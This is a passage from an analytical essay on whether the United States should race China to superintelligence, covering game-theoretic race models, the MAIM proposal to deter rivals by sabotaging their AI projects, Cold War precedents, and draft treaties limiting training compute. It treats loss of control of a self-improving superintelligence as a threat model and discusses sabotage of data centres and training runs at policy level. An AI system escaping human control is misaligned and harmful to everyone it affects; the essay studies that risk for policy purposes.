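Racing scores higher in both columns. The rival has the same payoffs, so both countries race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*, after a story about two suspects. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but when both betray, they end up worse off than if both had kept quiet.

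Besides cutting the score for a mutual race to 1, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the score for racing alone to 3, because winning may not bring a decisive strategic advantage:

| One's own country | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Races | 3 | 1 |

They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true in the strict sense, because racing no longer does better in every case. But racing is still dominant by the looser definition used for Lackey's table, because it never does worse and is still the best reply to a rival who races. A country that followed their table would race if it saw even a small chance that its rival would.

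The case for restraint therefore depends on their last revision, which raises the score for mutual restraint from 3 to 5. Countries that hold back together can cooperate on safety, and cooperation may make war less likely. With this change, each country does best by copying the other. This is a *stag hunt*, or trust dilemma. Two hunters can catch a stag together, but a hunter who doubts his partner will settle for a rabbit. If the scores were real quantities, holding back would be better as long as the rival had less than a two-thirds chance of racing. But the extra 2 points come from cooperation, so a country that pauses alone does not get them.

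All three versions favour racing against a rival who is certain to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on that case, because they think such certainty is unrealistic. If one country holds back, its rival has less to fear and is less likely to decide that mutual restraint is hopeless. A country that reads down each column of these tables separately makes the same mistake as the family with faulty wiring, because it ignores this effect.

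The effect can be large enough to reverse the conclusion drawn from the first table. Suppose the rival is 90 percent likely to race if one's own country races, but only 20 percent likely if it holds back. If the scores are again treated as real quantities, racing averages 2.2 and restraint 2.4. But if the rival is still 50 percent likely to race when one's own country holds back, restraint averages only 1.5 and racing is clearly better. The case for restraint therefore depends on showing that it influences the rival strongly, not just that it has some influence.

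### How the models treat a rival who races

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the American research organisation RAND, models two identical countries that each choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that gives less attention to risk. Exactly one country will develop AGI. It gets a benefit A, and the other gets a smaller benefit B. If only one accelerates, the slower country still has a chance x, less than one half, of being the one to develop AGI. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm c, which stands for dangers such as misuse, loss of control and war.

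Against a slow rival, accelerating raises a country's chance of being first from one half to 1 − x. This is worth the cost if

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

For example, let A be 100, B be 20 and x be 0.2. The left side is then 24. If c is 10, each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, and they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 30, each prefers the baseline pace as long as the other keeps to it, so mutual restraint is stable. A mutual race is also stable in this case.

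In this model, a country does better by accelerating if its rival accelerates, however large c is. That result depends on the assumption that one fast country imposes the whole cost on everyone, so a second adds no danger. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that dropping this assumption could change the game. In the example, if a second fast country raised the shared cost by more than 24, a country would do better not to match its rival.

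A supporter of racing can accept the model and still doubt that restraint is possible. Abraham and colleagues assume that the two governments agree on the size of c. If Washington thinks it is 30 and Beijing thinks it is 10, Beijing will accelerate whatever Washington does, and Washington's best reply is to accelerate too. Restraint is therefore stable only if both governments believe that AI is dangerous and each knows that the other believes it.

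Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives, so each can threaten to speed up permanently if the other cheats. The threat works best when AGI is far away and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. It weakens as AGI gets closer, because fewer rounds are left to punish cheating. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) extends this line of work at RAND by adding risks that accumulate along the way, such as misuse and the spread of dangerous systems. Root finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

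Roussel and colleagues reach a different result for when a rival races, because in their model only the winner's safety matters. A state that "pauses" still develops AI, but with maximum safety. It can still win, and there is no catastrophe if it does, so pausing can be worthwhile even while the rival races. Suppose two equally capable states are fairly sure what it takes to build superintelligence, and the winner gets everything. By the paper's formulas, each should race whatever the other does if loss of control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 1.6 and about 8.9 times, each should do what the other does. Above 8.9 times, each should pause even if the other races.

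The same model contains a case, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion," that should worry supporters of a pause. The leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway, and the country behind races because it sees a chance to overtake. This happens, for instance, if the leader would have an 80 percent chance of winning if both countries moved at the same speed, and loss of control is three times as bad as a safe win is good. Pausing is still the leader's best choice, but it does not stop the rival from racing.

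The LessWrong essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* answers Ash with a simpler model. If the rival is holding back, a country that builds superintelligence gets either the benefit of winning or the loss from doom. In this model, the probability of doom at which building stops being worthwhile is 50 percent if doom is as bad as winning is good, 10 percent if it is nine times as bad, and 1 percent if it is ninety-nine times as bad. Ash's figure is therefore far too high for anyone who thinks extinction is much worse than victory is good.

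How bad it would be to lose doesn't affect this threshold, since a country can't lose to a rival who isn't building. But it does affect how much a country has to trust its rival, so Ash's worry has force here. Suppose doom has a 10 percent chance and is twenty times as bad as winning is good. If losing is as bad as winning is good, holding back is better when the rival has less than a 55 percent chance of racing. If losing is five times as bad, that limit falls to about 29 percent. Someone who dreads Chinese domination can therefore agree that the race is a stag hunt and still reasonably choose to race.

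### Whether China is racing

The models leave open how likely China is to race, but there is some evidence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observed in 2025 that governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and developers were releasing many leading models for anyone to download. They would expect none of this in a real race. They also cite the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that neither Chinese rhetoric nor the public evidence on investment supports the view that China is racing to AGI.

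Rendall and colleagues came to a similar view in October 2026. They do not see the secrecy or technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they say China does not obviously talk or act in public as though it wants to reach superintelligence first. They quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a Chinese race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have privileged information and stand to gain from policies that favour competition. Even the United States has not raced consistently, since it has allowed Nvidia to ship powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

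Some evidence suggests that China is interested in superintelligence. Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, has announced a roadmap towards it with more than $53 billion of investment. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, used this example to argue that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Rendall and colleagues themselves cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. Abraham and colleagues, however, suggest that China may be focusing on getting AI into wide use, while the United States focuses on building the most advanced models.

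On balance, this evidence counts against the claim that the Chinese state is already in an all-out race. We can infer less from it about Chinese companies, which might reach superintelligence without a national programme. A supporter of racing can also argue that a government planning to overtake its rival would have good reason to keep its plans secret. Katzke and Futerman think it would struggle to hide the data centres and energy use. If they are right, the lack of visible signs is stronger evidence that China is not racing now, but a government can change its plans quickly.

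China's behaviour while the United States is racing doesn't show what China would do if the United States stopped. A pause might reassure the Chinese leadership, or it might convince them that they could now win. Supporters and opponents of racing both need an estimate of this response, and neither side has much evidence for one. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose an approach that doesn't depend on such an estimate. The United States would make itself more resilient and better able to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, rather than try to win the race or restrict its pace.

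### Whether a race defeats its own purpose

Rendall and colleagues argue that if the United States races, it could lose, it could provoke a war that might turn nuclear, or humanity could lose control of AI. The risk of losing is a problem for supporters of racing, who want to avoid Chinese domination. If talk of a race leads China to compete in earnest, the United States might lose a contest that would not otherwise have taken place.

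Katzke and Futerman argue from the racers' own premises. They grant that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. Such a government would see a rival's project as a threat to its existence and would have reason to attack before the project was finished. The United States could avoid this danger only if China didn't understand the importance of superintelligence, in which case China would not be racing; if the project stayed secret, which would be very hard; or if China expected to win, in which case it would have to be so close that the United States had no lead it could use to work on safety.

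They make a similar argument about control. To defeat every other military and every other AI system, a superintelligence would probably have to improve extremely fast, which would leave little time to develop methods of controlling it. Losing control of a system that powerful would be as dangerous as losing to China. Even if the system stayed under control, the few people in charge of it would have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens. That would make a coup much easier, so a race meant to protect democracy from China could end democracy in the United States.

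One reply to the argument about war is that governments can be partly convinced of superintelligence's importance. China might take it seriously enough to build it quickly, but not be sure enough of its importance to attack a nuclear power. Rendall and colleagues note that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine either country going to war over seemingly harmless activity. They also think a government might risk war if it saw an intelligence explosion under way in its rival's systems.

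A Chinese project would also risk losing control. If China is going to build superintelligence anyway, American restraint removes only the danger that American racing adds. Even with Katzke and Futerman's argument, therefore, we still need to know how China would respond. But they do show that racing carries more risk than its supporters usually count, so a smaller effect on China's behaviour would justify holding back.

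Katzke and Futerman believe that these dangers turn the race into a trust dilemma. In their illustration, a country scores 10 if it and its rival both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone. With these scores, a country should hold back unless it thinks its rival is at least about 90 percent likely to race. They therefore say that checks on compliance could be good enough even if they were far from perfect.

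Another example in the same paper sets a much stricter standard for stopping. The United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control. If it stops, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build it instead, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese dominance. A state that cares only about its own survival considers these outcomes equally bad, so Katzke and Futerman predict that it will build. In terms of the break-even ratio, q/p is 2 and G/L is 1. Such a state would stop only if the chance of China building were below 10 percent, whereas the scores in the trust dilemma put that threshold at almost 90 percent. The thresholds differ so much because the second example leaves out war and coups and treats human extinction as no worse for a state than defeat.

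### How the Soviet Union responded

American supporters of nuclear superiority often reasoned about the Soviet Union as Aschenbrenner reasons about China. They argued that if the Soviet leadership was going to build as many weapons as it could, American restraint would only leave the United States behind. McMahan, by contrast, suggested that American disarmament might prompt Soviet cuts.

The United States once had the kind of lead that Aschenbrenner wants. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*, recall that it was the only country with the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949. The monopoly brought great influence, but spies passed information from the Manhattan Project to the Soviet Union, and the arms race that followed put the United States in more danger than it had ever faced. President Kennedy estimated the chance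 of war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. The United States had also tried to use its lead to establish international control of atomic energy through the Baruch Plan of 1946, but the Soviet Union refused.

Fixed assumptions about the rival led to mistakes as well. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, and the United States expanded its own forces. By 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the United States was ahead.

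Later events give supporters of racing a better example. The United States stopped adding land-based long-range missiles in 1967, when it had 1,054, but the Soviet Union kept building and had more by 1970. The United States was meanwhile developing missiles that could each carry several warheads, so this was not a clean test of restraint.

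## Deterring a rival by threatening to disable its AI projects

Whether a government races or holds back, it can't be sure how its rival will respond. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which is meant to control that response with a threat. Each state warns that it will disable any foreign project that comes close to superintelligence, and expects its rivals to do the same to its own projects.

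### How the threat would work

The argument begins with the premise that a country in control of a superintelligence could develop weapons no one else can match, and perhaps even defeat a nuclear deterrent. If the country lost control, the system would endanger other countries as much as its own. Other governments therefore have reason to fear the project however well its safety research goes. Promises would do little to reassure them. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that Russia would take no comfort from an American assurance that superintelligence would serve only peaceful purposes.

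The main worry in *Superintelligence Strategy* is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors, with very little human supervision. This could set off the intelligence explosion that Aschenbrenner described.

States have ways to disrupt a rival's AI project. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, frontier AI depends on billions of dollars of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A government that expects rivals to wreck its project before it is finished has less reason to start it. If the United States and China both reason this way, they will develop AI more slowly and neither will try to dominate the other.

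A state would begin with espionage and covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks and physical attacks on AI infrastructure, and finally threaten things unrelated to AI. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI, argues that this escalation ladder gives the target a chance to back down at each stage and lets the attacker find out whether mild measures are enough before trying harsher ones.

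Hendrycks and his co-authors also propose measures to keep the standoff stable. Governments would discuss in advance which activities they consider intolerable, explain how they would escalate, and open their data centres to some form of inspection. They would also avoid protecting those data centres so heavily that rivals could no longer threaten them. This counterintuitive restraint has a Cold War precedent. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the superpowers agreed to limit their missile defences, which left both open to retaliation.

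Critics have disagreed about whether MAIM is a forecast or a proposal. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney found the MAIM paper unclear on this point and assessed it only as a forecast. Delaney's later review of the debate, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, concluded that the paper defends both. MAIM's forecast is that states will sabotage threatening projects because they can and have strong reasons to. Its recommendation is that states should preserve this mutual vulnerability and add rules to it. Someone can expect sabotage but think it a disaster to be avoided, or welcome the standoff but doubt that it will ever form.

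### Seeing a project and knowing when to act

Abecassis takes a checklist of seven conditions from deterrence theory. The state making the threat must be able to see what its rival is doing, and it must have drawn a line that the rival understands and can't get around. It must also have the means to act and the will to use them. The rival must respond to costs and benefits, and must expect to lose more from crossing the line than it would gain.

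Large data centres are easy to find at present, but Wildeford and Delaney warn that developers might hide future ones underground or spread the computing over many sites. A foreign spy who can see a data centre may still be unable to tell how capable the system inside it is. Abecassis notes that even the developers have trouble judging this. They haven't been able to predict, for example, how good their next model will be at finding software vulnerabilities, and a model can improve considerably after its main training is over.

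Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* contrasts two surprises, Sputnik in 1957 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's cheap and capable models more recently, with the detection of a secret Soviet nuclear test in Kazakhstan in August 1949. British and American aircraft carrying paper filters collected radioactive particles from the explosion. But this detection would have come too late for a policy like MAIM, which requires a government to detect a weapon before it is finished. Before the test, the Central Intelligence Agency had thought 1953 the most likely year for a Soviet bomb.

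Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis objects that this is circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish violations it can't detect without inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies already spy on foreign AI projects and need little encouragement to prepare attacks on them. Verification could come later and gradually replace spying. That would resolve the circularity, provided the early intelligence is good enough to keep the first threats from being badly misdirected.

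Where to draw the line is more disputed. Hendrycks's example of a *red line*, meaning a threshold that would provoke sabotage, is a fleet of thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. Abecassis thinks this is about the latest point at which a rival could react, since the recursive self-improvement might finish before the rival had identified it and responded. Wildeford and Delaney worry about "salami slicing", in which a country advances in steps so small that no single one seems to justify an attack. AI systems take over research gradually, so there may be no obvious day on which it becomes fully automated.

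Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which leaves time to act. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need precise lines. For example, American generals have said that they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid.

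The comparison with the grid is only partly convincing. It suggests that a vague threat can make people cautious, but everyone would notice a national blackout, and the attacker would know that it had done something drastic. Two governments could look at the same AI laboratory and honestly disagree about whether anything drastic had happened. Abecassis would rather draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Those are easier to monitor, but stopping there would delay many of the benefits of AI and turn MAIM into something close to an enforced pause.

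### Whether sabotage could stop a project

There is little evidence on sabotage, and most of it suggests that sabotage delays projects without ending them. Abecassis says that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. He expects an attack on AI hardware to face similar difficulties, because the machines differ from one another and operators could switch them off once they noticed the attack. If an attack corrupted a model during training, the developers would lose only the work done since their last good copy. In two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's projects. Abecassis reports that this slowed progress but he has never seen it halt development, though he admits that the sample is limited.

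Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND published an early critique of MAIM in 2025. Mazarr recalls that they thought neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and that a state which reached superintelligence before the attack could use it to prevent the attack. In defense of MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that protecting a project against every kind of sabotage would take so much time and money that the project would fall behind. Delaney adds that an attacker may not need to destroy anything. If China planted malicious code in an American training run, or merely claimed that it had, the United States might not dare to use the resulting system for military purposes.

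Rehman and his colleagues also objected that, even if sabotage usually works, a state has little more to lose by defying the threat than by obeying it. A state that obeys gives up its project, which is also what it would lose if it defied the threat and was attacked.

Some simple algebra shows how much this matters. Let V be what a state expects to gain if it gets superintelligence, compared with stopping, and let K be what it loses if it tries and fails, again compared with stopping. K includes the wasted money and any further punishment. If s is the chance that sabotage succeeds, then trying is worthwhile when

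(1 − s) × V > s × K

If V is 100 and K is only 10, sabotage has to succeed more than about 91 percent of the time to make trying a bad bet. If K is 100, it has to succeed more than half the time. These figures are invented, but they show that when the prize is world dominance, a threat that puts only the project at risk has to be nearly certain to work. A less reliable threat needs a much larger punishment. A government that doubts it could control superintelligence will set V lower, which makes it easier to deter.

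Abecassis describes the same choice in terms of deterrence theory. A state can deter a rival by *denial*, which means persuading it that its project will fail, or by *punishment*, which means persuading it that the consequences will outweigh the benefits even if the project succeeds. Denial is usually more stable. He doubts that sabotage can stop a determined state from building superintelligence, so he expects MAIM to end up relying on punishment, which carries a much greater risk of war.

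In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM would be useful even against a state that refuses to stop. Repeated attacks would slow the state down, and defending against them would divert resources from research. If it kept hardening its project and refusing to negotiate, its rivals would also learn something about its intentions. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to gain time, but it is a weaker claim than the original one that no power would dare to try. Hendrycks and Khoja still believe, however, that a state expecting such a response would hold back.

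*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) explains that the threat also requires AI companies to have security strong enough to stop terrorists and other private groups from stealing advanced models, yet weak enough for foreign governments to watch the projects and sabotage them. Delaney suggests that someone who prefers MAIM to an American race might therefore advise against the highest level of cybersecurity. Any national security official would find that advice hard to accept.

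### Whether an attack would stay limited

China could hardly rely on the United States to accept the loss of its most advanced AI project without retaliating. Wildeford and Delaney point to the 2018 American nuclear posture review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer to risk American domination rather than nuclear war. McMahan also judged nuclear war to be worse than domination when he argued for disarmament, and a government that agreed with him would struggle to make a credible MAIM threat.

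For MAIM to work, China has to be willing to risk a war and the United States has to be unwilling. Delaney says this might happen because China would be trying to avoid subjugation, while the United States would be giving up only a chance of dominance and could still get most of what it wants in a world where both countries survive. China would also have to slow its own projects, since the Americans would be much less likely to yield to a country that was bombing or hacking them while it raced ahead. But American leaders might see giving way as weakness, or think China was bluffing.

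The fear of a mistake makes matters worse. Mazarr quotes an earlier passage in which he and his RAND colleagues predicted that each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", which could lead to "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information and sudden breakthroughs could cause a war, but they say that any race to superintelligence has this problem. They argue that MAIM reduces it, because governments would have talked beforehand and could try mild responses before violent ones.

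Criticising MAIM does not remove the risk of preventive attacks, since a frightened government might attack without ever having heard of the theory. The relevant comparison is between a world in which governments have announced and prepared such attacks and one in which they haven't. Announcing the threat could make a rival more careful, or it could persuade the rival to hide its projects, which would make mistakes more likely. Neither MAIM's supporters nor its critics have shown which effect is larger.

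Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cautiously favour deterrence over racing because it slows both sides down rather than speeding them up. But their support depends on the lower stages of the ladder remaining available. Better surveillance could make covert sabotage infeasible, and better security could defeat cyberattacks. States would then have only missiles to threaten with, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider dangerously unstable.

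In 2026 the argument moved from theory towards contingency planning. On 27 August the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published a report in which its researcher Jacob Stokes recommended that the United States rehearse how and when it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. At an event the following week he discussed options ranging from diplomacy to physical strikes on Chinese data centres, and conceded that strikes could lead to full-scale war, according to a Taiwanese news report, 蕃新聞's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026). The arms analyst William Hartung called the idea extremely reckless. Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, wrote that China should treat such a strike as a declaration of war and retaliate against targets including the American mainland.

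Hu doesn't speak for the Chinese government, and he presented his threat as a way to prevent a war. But he responded as Wildeford and Delaney had predicted, by threatening retaliation to deter the sabotage. Stokes's CNAS report (2026) also weakens the case for striking early. It argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a country would still have to turn the technology into wealth and military power.

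Mazarr has since proposed almost the reverse of MAIM. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and each would disperse and harden its data centres so that an attack would achieve little. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, with no single moment at which one country could seize control. If he is right, there will also be no good moment to attack. Frelinger and Mueller of RAND also want a more resilient AI industry.

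The two camps give contradictory advice about data centres. MAIM requires them to stay vulnerable so that nobody can race to superintelligence without risking attack, while the RAND proposal is to protect them so that nobody gains by attacking. Which approach is better depends largely on how fast AI advances. If recursive self-improvement can carry one country far ahead in a few months, hardening data centres would protect the most dangerous project in the world. If progress is as gradual as Mazarr expects, leaving them exposed mainly creates an opportunity for war.

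### The nearest nuclear precedent

MAIM is named after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which each superpower could destroy the other even after a surprise attack. Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made MAD work, including that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, that the victim knows who launched it, and that enough weapons survive for devastating retaliation. They find that most of these features are absent or doubtful in MAIM.

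Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this holds MAIM to the wrong standard. A state following MAIM doesn't wait to be attacked before acting, so it doesn't need weapons that can survive a first strike. The threat also doesn't depend on identifying the saboteur, since a project can be too risky to start even if the saboteur would remain anonymous. This reply answers some of the seven objections, but not those about visibility and red lines. It also makes the nuclear comparison much less reassuring because, as Mazarr says, MAD kept the peace by ensuring that neither side could gain from striking first, whereas MAIM's policy is to strike first.

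A closer precedent dates from the four years when only the United States had atomic bombs. In January 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, wrote that if the United States were realistic, it would not let any country that was not a firm ally possess atomic weapons, and would destroy such a country's capacity to make them before it became a threat. In the same period, Bertrand Russell argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of atomic energy. President Truman publicly rejected preventive war in 1950.

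| Policy | What triggers the use of force | Who has nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual assured destruction | A nuclear attack | Both sides |
| Preventive war, as some Americans proposed in the 1940s | A rival's attempt to build the bomb | Only the side making the threat |
| MAIM | A rival's approach to superintelligence | Both sides, in the case of the United States and China |

Strategists usually call an attack *pre-emptive* if it forestalls an enemy attack that seems imminent, and *preventive* if it stops a rival from becoming stronger. Hendrycks and Khoja describe MAIM as pre-emption and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. By these definitions both are closer to prevention, because the target has not prepared an attack. They could reply that the distinction does not hold if superintelligence would let its owner win immediately.

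MAIM begins with covert sabotage, which is milder than what Groves had in mind. But it is more dangerous in that China and the United States can each destroy the other's cities, whereas the Soviet Union had no atomic bombs with which to answer an American attack in 1946. American officials also considered attacking China's nuclear facilities before its first test in 1964, but decided against it even though China could not yet have retaliated with nuclear weapons.

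In the RAND study *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine when AGI might lead to preventive war. In their framework, the pressure to attack depends on how large and lasting a shift in power leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would stand to lose, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. They conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one.

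This second finding fits awkwardly with MAIM, in which the country that is behind restrains the leader. If Burdette and Demelash are right, the leader has more reason to use force. A country that already had AGI could sabotage rivals trying to catch up, and so protect the dominance that MAIM was designed to prevent.

Their study also finds that an attack is most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, as quoted by Clark (2025) in *Import AI 430*. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that MAIM will work unless governments hold such beliefs with great confidence. Convincing leaders that superintelligence matters therefore makes the threat more credible but also makes war more likely. Burdette and Demelash suggest reducing that danger with dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, which agrees with Mazarr's position.

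### The probabilities that MAIM adds

A policy table with a row for MAIM needs more than the two probabilities p and q. Sabotage stops a dangerous project only if the rival notices the project in time, decides to act and succeeds. If each step has an 80 percent chance, given the steps before it, sabotage stops the project about 51 percent of the time. Otherwise the project continues, with its original risks of loss of control and domination. The threat would also deter governments from starting some of these projects, but nobody has a way to measure how many.

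Delaney estimates the probability of a similar chain of events. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China will respond with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying these gives about 25 percent for all three steps. The estimates are one well-informed person's judgements, and he treats the steps as largely independent, though he notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate. The calculation doesn't include a probability of nuclear war.

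There is more evidence about detection than about sabotage. Governments can find large data centres and have often stolen technical secrets, but they have also misjudged their rivals' progress, as the United States did with the Soviet bomb. The evidence that sabotage would succeed comes from Stuxnet and the tabletop exercises. Stuxnet is a single case involving different machines, and the exercises can only reflect what their designers and players believe about sabotage. Iran's bombing of Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026 shows that states can hit such buildings and are sometimes willing to, but it is little evidence of whether an attack could stop a large national programme.

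The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 largely because of weapons programmes that turned out not to exist, after years of inspections and spying. It is not known how often governments would make similar mistakes about AI projects. A government can reduce the chance of a mistaken attack by waiting for better evidence, but waiting also makes it more likely to miss a real recursion. The faster it thinks AI could progress, the more false alarms it will have to accept.

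Small annual risks add up if the standoff lasts. As a made-up example, suppose there is a 2 percent chance of a mistaken attack each year, and a 10 percent chance that such an attack leads to nuclear war. The risk of war from this source alone would be about 2 percent over a decade. If the chance of escalation were 50 percent, the ten-year risk would be nearly 10 percent. No evidence rules out either escalation figure.

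Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007 without starting a larger war, but neither Iraq nor Syria had nuclear weapons. Delaney observes that nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct conflict with each other. That record is at least as good a reason to think that neither the United States nor China would attack the other's AI projects as to think that they would stop before a limited attack became a nuclear war. If neither would attack, the threat would not deter a rival that recognized this.

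## The case for pausing, alone or by agreement

Supporters of a pause want states to hold back by choice, rather than out of fear as supporters of MAIM do. People use "pause" for two policies. A unilateral pause corresponds to unilateral disarmament, and an agreed pause corresponds to arms control. Hardin's reply to Lackey drew much the same distinction between unilateral and mutual disarmament. If rivals pause together and keep their word, loss of control and domination both become less likely, so nobody has to decide how many times worse one is than the other. The case for an agreed pause then depends on how likely the agreement is to fail and how bad things would be if it did.

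### What the advocates propose

Nearly all the leading advocates of a pause want one made by agreement. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI drafted a treaty for this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone, and that developers elsewhere would probably catch up in a couple of years if only the United States and China stopped. Rendall and colleagues want the United States to act alone as well as with others, but they recommend work on safety rather than a halt. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but no leading laboratory stopped.

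Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI make the most pessimistic case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. If they are right, it doesn't matter which country wins a race, and fear of domination can't justify entering one. Scher and colleagues take a similar view of the danger, but they think even a 10 percent chance of extinction would be reason enough to stop. They point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly. The comparison shows how unusual a 10 percent risk would be. But requiring safer reactors doesn't give a hostile power the chance to dominate the country, and supporters of racing think an American halt would. The treaty is meant to meet that objection by stopping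 China too.

MIRI's earlier report, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, asks for less at first. It wants governments to build an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world, before they decide whether to use it. People who disagree about the risk could still support that. The report compares four courses that events might take:

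| Course of events | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch, then a halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| American national project to win the race | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation, much as now | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Mutual threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

"Lock-in" here means a lasting bad order, such as a stable worldwide dictatorship. The ratings are the MIRI team's own judgements. The low rating for war is the most doubtful, because the treaty the team published six months later allows military strikes on states that try to build superintelligence.

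### Limits on chips, training and research

The draft treaty would limit the number of FLOP, or basic arithmetic operations, used to train a model. Nobody could train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP, and any training run above 10^22 would need approval and monitoring. Developers could train existing models further, but with no more than 10^23 FLOP. Everyone could keep using existing models. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the treaty would prohibit training a new model with that much computation.

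Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent in other hardware, would have to move them to a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed they perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so someone cheating with a cluster small enough to escape monitoring would need at least two years to reach the banned total.

Better algorithms would gradually undo this protection. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a particular level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years, the same 16 chips could do in about four weeks what once took them two years. The treaty would therefore also ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, while allowing narrower work such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting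 research, but think governments would otherwise eventually need to monitor home computers.

Research is harder to monitor than chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for interviews and intelligence agencies to cover, and the treaty would offer whistleblowers protection and asylum. They concede that a few people with ordinary hardware might develop a new approach unnoticed. Waiting makes the problem worse because, by the same trend, a model trained at the limit in November 2026 could match one that needed three times as much computation in November 2025, when they published the draft. That is close to the amount of computation used to train DeepSeek-R1.

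### Plan A and the case for slowing down

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a different proposal in *AI 2040*, a scenario by Thomas Larsen and colleagues. Under the scenario's Plan A, a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

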